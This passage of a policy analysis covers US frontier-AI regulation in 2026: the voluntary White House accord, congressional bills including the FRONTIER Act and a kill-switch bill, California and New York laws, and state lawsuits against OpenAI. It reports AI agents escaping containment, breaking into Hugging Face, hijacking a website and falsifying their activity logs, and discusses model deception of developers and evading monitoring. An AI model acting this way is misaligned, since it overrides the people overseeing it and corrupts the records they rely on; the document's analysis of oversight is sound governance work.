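Companies also have a legal interest in such standards. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. A developer that gets sued could cite the four layers as evidence that it took reasonable care. But the document could hurt a developer that signed it and then failed to set up the controls.

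### The case for voluntary controls

The administration mainly argues that developers can police themselves better than outsiders can. Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who misused the models. He called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

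Complexity is a weak reason to avoid outside scrutiny, since METR and AISI have both investigated frontier models in detail and the accord relies on outside evaluators. A stronger argument is that these evaluators need the developer's help. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it the agents' records, and a company that expects punishment might share less. That is a reason to protect companies that report problems, which a law could also do.

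Voluntary schemes can also be quick, and they are easier to change as the technology develops. Six competitors accepted a common structure on one day in September and agreed on dates about nine weeks later. By contrast, the Biden administration never finished the reporting rule it proposed in 2024. The six companies did not have to accept much, though, and promising a safety policy is usually faster than carrying it out.

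Competition with China is the other main argument. The fact sheet accompanying the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), presents the order as a way to keep the United States the global leader in AI. Axios reports that the administration has resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines, because it does not want to hold back American developers.

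The size of this drawback depends on the control. A full 30-day test would delay a model's release to trusted partners by at most a month, and less if other preparations continued during the test. AISI estimated that closed models were four to seven months ahead of recent Chinese open-weight models. A month is a significant part of that lead, but the test would delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities as well as their commercial use. Making the same test compulsory would not in itself lengthen it.

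Some supporters of light regulation also think more work remains. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. He adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

### Criticism of the accord

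Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the approach altogether. He told NPR that the risks could be reduced only through "robust legal liability, regulation" and changes to the race between developers. In his view, that race pushes companies into unsafe decisions, and the public bears the consequences. Voluntary controls do little to relieve this pressure, because a company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that does not.

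Safety advocates quoted by The News International say that "morally binding" does not mean enforceable. As a partial exception, the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could bring a case against a developer that falsely advertised its compliance. Simply withdrawing from the accord would not be deceptive.

Another weakness is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. The accord's four layers resemble the checks on a US public company's accounts, where managers run controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the results and a board committee oversees the process. Public companies also choose and pay their auditors, but federal law makes them publish the auditor's opinion, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The accord has neither safeguard, so a developer could choose a lenient evaluator and keep an unfavourable report to itself.

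Representative Trahan's proposal for the government to accredit private auditors would address part of this problem. Requiring at least a summary of each audit to be published would address another part by letting customers and investors compare developers.

Companies can also stop cooperating, as Anthropic did in September when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The accord would not penalise a signatory that dropped its auditor in the same way.

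### Pressure to take part

A developer can in theory refuse all of this without penalty, but the government has several ways to disadvantage one that refuses. It can give its business to competitors or leave the developer's customers off the list of trusted partners. The Commerce Department can also restrict a model under export-control law, as it did in June.

Anthropic has the most reason to take this seriously because the department can still reimpose its licence requirement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, is a vice chair of the task force that now oversees the accord. When Michael attended the December meeting, Anthropic was still asking a court to overturn that exclusion.

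This pressure helps explain why six rival companies signed, but it is stronger on developers with large government contracts or many foreign customers, which have more to lose. Because the testing framework is secret, a company also cannot check whether officials are asking more of it than of its competitors.

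## The bills in Congress

A company that drops out of the September accord faces no penalty. Several bills in Congress would replace such promises with legal duties, but none had become law by early December 2026. Their sponsors disagree most about who may stop a dangerous model and how much state law Congress should override.

The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the Senate, Mark Warner has proposed two bills, John Kennedy has one, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have another. Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate draft, and Anthropic has circulated its own. Four of these proposals compare as follows:

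| | Warner's July bill | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models skilled at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| **Duties and fines** | Register the model and give the NSA its weights 21 days before release; at least $100,000 a day | Publish a report on each model by its release; up to $1 million a day | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Undergo periodic outside evaluation |
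| **Reports** | Voluntary incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Proof of precautions, if the Commerce Secretary asks | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| **Who can block a model** | No one | The Commerce Secretary | The government | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **What they must show** | Not applicable | An imminent catastrophic risk | That the model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
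| **State law** | Not among its main provisions | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

### Warner's bills on access before release

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Development Act in July. It would require developers to do what the White House framework only invites them to do. The NSA would get access to a covered model at least 21 days before it went on the market, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Developers would also have to register each model and hand over its weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. If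 officials sought only the minimum, the penalty would be about $36.5 million a year, which a developer with billions in revenue could treat as a business expense.

With a model's weights, the NSA could test the model without its filters, but it would also have to protect another copy of the weights from theft by foreign intelligence services.

King & Spalding notes that the NSA could not stop the release or make the company fix anything. The 21 days would give officials time to protect government systems or to use another power, such as export controls.

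The U.S. Senate (2026) text defines a frontier model by what it can do or what someone could modify it to do. Including modifications matters for open-weight models because users can add dangerous skills after release. But a developer may struggle to tell whether its model performs well enough at risky tasks to meet the definition. The duty also applies only if the developer plans to put the model on the market, so it would not have covered the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

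Warner followed this in September with a stricter bill. It would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release, more than twice as early as the July bill would. It would also make incident reports compulsory, due within 30 days, or within 72 hours for some incidents.

### The Kennedy and Hawley–Blumenthal bills

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, better known as the kill switch bill. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to install an emergency shut-off, according to Mark's *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026).

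A shut-off helps only if someone knows when to use it. The UK's AI Security Institute stopped its runaway test within an hour of its security team's alert, but three days after the agents first took unsanctioned actions. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in July but did not realise that they had broken into Hugging Face. Kennedy's bill would have been most useful alongside rules on monitoring.

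Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, favour compulsory testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have required companies to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme and barred those that refused from deploying the models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban superintelligence.

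### The FRONTIER Act

This is the bill that safety advocates considered stronger than Anthropic's. It grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same training threshold as Biden's 2023 order, 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

- Any developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
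- A large developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. A company is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.
- A very large developer must also hire a verification organisation that holds a government licence. The limits here are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

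The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own plan, while the verification organisation judges whether the plan is good enough. The organisation reports to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so executives cannot hide bad findings from the department. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the report. The department can revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence from the industry or approves models that turn out to be inadequately protected. Trahan had called for this kind of government accreditation.

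Under the size limits, a start-up that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned less than $50 million would not count as a large developer, however capable its model was. The department may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the act until Congress amended it.

The bill also counts a limited release, such as Project Glasswing, as a release unless the outsiders receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer that shares a model confidentially for security reasons can delay the public report, but it must give the department the report by the time the sharing begins.

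#### Incidents and internal use

Large developers would have to send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The verifiers would also examine internal use. These rules could have covered OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in.

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, "loss of control" and, in some cases, a model's deception of its own developer. The bill does not define loss of control. If the term covers agents that take over an internal system, OpenAI would have had to report to the government in early July, around the time it resumed testing and the break-in began. If it covers only an escape to outside computers, the deadline would have been about July 23, two days after OpenAI told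 the public.

#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

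- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

An order goes through up to four stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgement. He must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
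2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only after a fresh finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but it stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

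Anyone who violates an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison.

This procedure would correct several faults that critics found in the June letter to Anthropic. An order must state the conditions for ending it and, where a fix is possible, what the company should do. Congress must receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

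Until the department issues a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The June letter lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length would have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it. The department also runs the hearing on its own order, so for up to 45 days a company can only bring a constitutional claim or try to persuade the officials who stopped its model. The department cannot repeat a provisional order on the same facts, which limits the potential for abuse.

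The bill makes these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who ignored that rule would be acting against the will of Congress, which is the category in which presidential power is weakest of the three Justice Jackson described. However, the June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. Officials could try to restrict a model the same way again by citing that reason, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their actual reason.

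The bill's definition of risk would also have affected the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same software flaws. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose model. Anthropic could still have argued that help with hacking is "publicly available" when several rival models offer it. Congress would do well to settle this in the text, because the same comparison will come up in almost any dispute about a jailbreak.

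### The Senate draft

Three senators have led the Senate talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They have not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the known terms, which come from Reuters' interviews with Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

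The draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that a company was designing its products this way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

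A duty of care can cover new dangers without a new law, because the standard of reasonable care changes with the technology. It could apply to containment during internal tests as well as to finished products, depending on the final wording. Its weakness is that a developer may not know whether its precautions were sufficient until a regulator or judge examines them, perhaps after an accident.

The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power officials should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

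Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. If the final bill addressed only those risks, it would not cover the hacking that dominated 2026.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, and a spokesperson said it represented policies the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

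Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The FRONTIER Act also lets companies pay for their own assessments, but it requires verifiers to hold a licence. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the department could not set standards for them. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a prediction by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The September accord has the same weakness.

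Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but better in a few respects. It has good provisions on companies' security, and it deals with the risks of using AI to automate AI research and with failures of containment like the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer.

### Blocking by an official or by a court

The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would both let the government keep a model off the market. Under the Senate draft, an official would decide, and the company would have to go to court to reverse the decision. Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department go to court first. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a federal judge in Washington would decide, so the developer could carry on until the judge ruled against it.

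The department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Senate negotiators have not agreed on an equivalent test. Officials who could block any model they consider "unsafe" would have far more discretion than officials who must first find an imminent risk of catastrophe.

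Anthropic's draft would also require the judge to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The department would have to make its own detailed case and could not rely solely on an alarming report from an evaluator. The blocking power that Amodei requested in June would have relied on outside assessments, which the leaked draft gives much less weight.

The judge must then consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, since the department must prove a grave risk before the judge can issue an order. But the developer's lawyers could argue that the harms of blocking the model should count for more because the text lists only those.

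The two drafts could have led to different outcomes in the dispute over Fable 5. Under the Senate draft, the department could have blocked the model on June 12 if it judged the model unsafe, and Anthropic would have had to sue to lift the block. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would have stayed online while a judge compared the NSA's view that an attacker could remove its safeguards with the more favourable view of CAISI, the department's own testers. The government would probably have struggled to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from the few minor flaws Anthropic described. It might have had a better chance if the NSA had shown the judge how far an attacker could extend the jailbreak.

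#### Reasons for and against court approval

Anthropic has good reason to distrust official discretion. In the case over the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism, though the D.C. Circuit later took a different view of a parallel exclusion. Requiring officials to prove the danger to a judge would make it harder for them to punish a company in the name of safety. It would also protect Anthropic's competitors from a future administration that favoured Anthropic.

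Going to court takes time. Lin issued her first injunction 23 days after the Pentagon's formal designation, which was quick. A judge can act faster in an emergency, but would first need to understand technical and perhaps classified evidence about a model only days old. If the developer released the weights while the case was pending, a later order could not recover the copies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

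The FRONTIER Act allows a quick order but makes the company wait too long for a court, while Anthropic's draft provides an independent judge but requires the whole case to be heard before any order is issued. Congress could combine the two methods by letting an official stop a model for a week or two, after which the order would lapse unless the government proved its case to a judge who owed it no deference. This would protect the public during the most urgent period and give the company an independent hearing soon afterwards.

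Even with faster procedures, high thresholds would exclude much of what happened in 2026. The known damage from the Hugging Face break-in was far below $1 billion. The autumn attacks were many smaller intrusions, not a single disaster that could be attributed to one model. An emergency power would be most useful against a model like Mythos Preview if its developer planned to sell it to everyone before defenders had repaired the flaws it could find. Smaller incidents need the routine rules on monitoring, audits and reports.

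### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, divides people who otherwise want similar safety rules. Supporters want one national standard so that developers do not have to satisfy different auditors and reporting rules in each state for the same model. Opponents fear that Congress will replace stronger state laws with weaker federal rules.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal ceiling would forbid states from adding stricter rules, which a federal floor would allow. Other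 critics wanted the states to keep leading on AI protections.

The FRONTIER Act, which sets no end date, would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws it would displace. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and then sue developers that broke the federal rules. That would allow some enforcement even if a president chose not to enforce the act.

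The bill would override state rules as soon as it became law, because its preemption section has no later starting date. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans for managing risk, and assessments by licensed verifiers could take 18 months or more to become compulsory. For part of that time, developers would face neither the state duties nor the federal ones that replace them. Congress could prevent this with a small amendment that keeps each state rule in force until the matching federal one begins.

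Anthropic's draft would go further, stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court to restrict a frontier model. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set or update standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once state laws were gone. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make the department annually review its requirements for developers' plans. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding the states should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time".

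*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the reaction put the company on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

### What happened to the bills

The Senate came closest to agreement in early September. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By the next day, they again disagreed about how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

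The other senators had no date for a vote. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 15 that senators did not expect the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals to advance. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans did, but that both parties were divided internally.

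Kennedy tried to avoid the delay by asking the Senate for unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative website that supported Paul, reports that he cited risks and the need to better understand AI regulation. Kennedy had introduced the bill only that week, and Paul's objection was partly about haste. A committee hearing could have addressed that objection by letting senators examine how a shut-off would work.

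Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold one after all. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the November elections. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on a bill and that he was "frustrated by that".

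On the same day, he blocked Warner's request to pass the September bill by unanimous consent. Approval would have sent the bill to the House while Cruz's talks were unfinished. Belmore reports that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

#### After the November elections

Cruz had said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027. Like any other bill, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate bills will lapse if they have not passed by then, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

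With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will choose the committee chairs in the new Congress and decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee's agenda, which should help supporters of mandatory government testing. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Hawley and Kennedy are plausible supporters because both have sponsored AI safety bills, but neither is certain to accept a Democratic version. Other Republicans may insist on a bill that preempts state AI laws, which could drive away some Democrats.

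Preemption could also help win over President Trump, who has urged Congress to replace differing state AI laws with one federal standard. But he has so far preferred voluntary commitments over new legal duties for developers, and he could veto a bill he considered too strict. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate even if every Democrat backed the bill.

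## State laws and state lawsuits

Three states have passed binding rules for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The California and New York laws rely on published plans, incident reports and fines, and neither lets the state stop a developer from releasing a model.

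### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Most duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the required topics, including independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. The developer must review the framework every year. Before releasing a new or modified model, it must also publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments.

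Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and can choose strict or lax measures, but California's attorney general can seek a fine if the company fails to follow them. The law therefore gives legal force to a company's own safety promises, unlike the White House accord.

The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

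| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Who receives them** | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum fine per violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
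| **Who enforces the law** | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it to match California's SB 53 more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, dropped that ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53. The remaining differences include the shorter reporting deadline and the new office's power to write rules, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as part of a separate state standard.

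The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports a higher maximum in New York for repeat violations, but that fine would still be small by comparison. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would allow fines of up to $1 million a day.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the July break-in

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

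The law requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

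The break-in injured no one, so only the provision on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the break-in might meet some parts of that provision. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. But in July the public did not know whether the agents had hidden their actions, and the incident's link to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage was remote.

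The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow testified, when METR's report in late August showed that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The requirement of greater catastrophic risk was still open to argument, since almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability could raise that risk somewhat. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

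New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act and Illinois' law define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state needs a report to judge whether a model deceived its developer or became more dangerous, but the definition makes the developer answer those questions before it knows whether it has to report. They would instead require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, and security failures. Developers would have to report theft of weights or loss of control even if it caused no harm.

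The quarterly summaries could give the state some information about internal testing, but they cover only assessments a company carried out. A company that must share its findings has a reason to assess less thoroughly unless the law sets a minimum standard. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

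### California's plans for stricter rules

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, a way to shut models down and incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then wrote SB 53 as a narrower replacement.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Its reporting rule would have applied to a model acting on its own, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could therefore have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. The audit requirement had a better chance of making a difference, because auditors could have examined the company's safety procedures before July. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna preferred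 federal regulation.

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for more outside scrutiny (StateScoop, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

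On September 18, Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- state-written safety standards for all AI developers, in place of standards that each company chooses
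- independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These proposals would close most of the gaps that the summer's incidents exposed, but they are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. A federal law that preempts state rules could block some of the proposals.

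### The lawsuits by Florida and California

State attorneys general can also sue developers under general laws on consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance. Florida and California have both sued OpenAI under such laws, and they are asking for more than they could get under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

#### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the Hugging Face break-in. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint focuses on harm from ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation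 state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that its examples include a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot.

On September 28, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that Uthmeier argues OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology.

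The request for a halt goes further than anything in the state laws on frontier AI. A judge would normally need to find that Florida is likely to win its case and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Evidence that ChatGPT harmed its users may support limits on minors' access, but it is weaker support for stopping research on models that no customer has used. The July break-in is more relevant to stopping research, but OpenAI's public account of how its containment failed is not an admission that it cannot control its models. A county-level judge in Florida may also hesitate to halt a California company's research everywhere.

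#### California's suit over the break-in

California's case deals directly with the intrusions. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that they tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and ignored or missed warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while it broke its own policies.

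According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If the figure of 80 is right, the investigation uncovered within weeks incidents that SB 53's reporting rules had not brought to light.

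The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows only fines, while a judge can use the older laws to order changes in how a company operates. The state wants OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices, remove the danger to the public, repay money it obtained improperly and give up related profits.

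It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements to individual customers. The orders on testing and monitoring would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. California has used it against big manufacturers, and in 2017 a state appeals court upheld a ruling that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. OpenAI's tests are a less familiar kind of nuisance, and the company can argue that its new safeguards have removed the danger. California responds that the danger continues because OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July.

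OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable incidents, but their disclosures do not address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. The case was less than three weeks old in early December.

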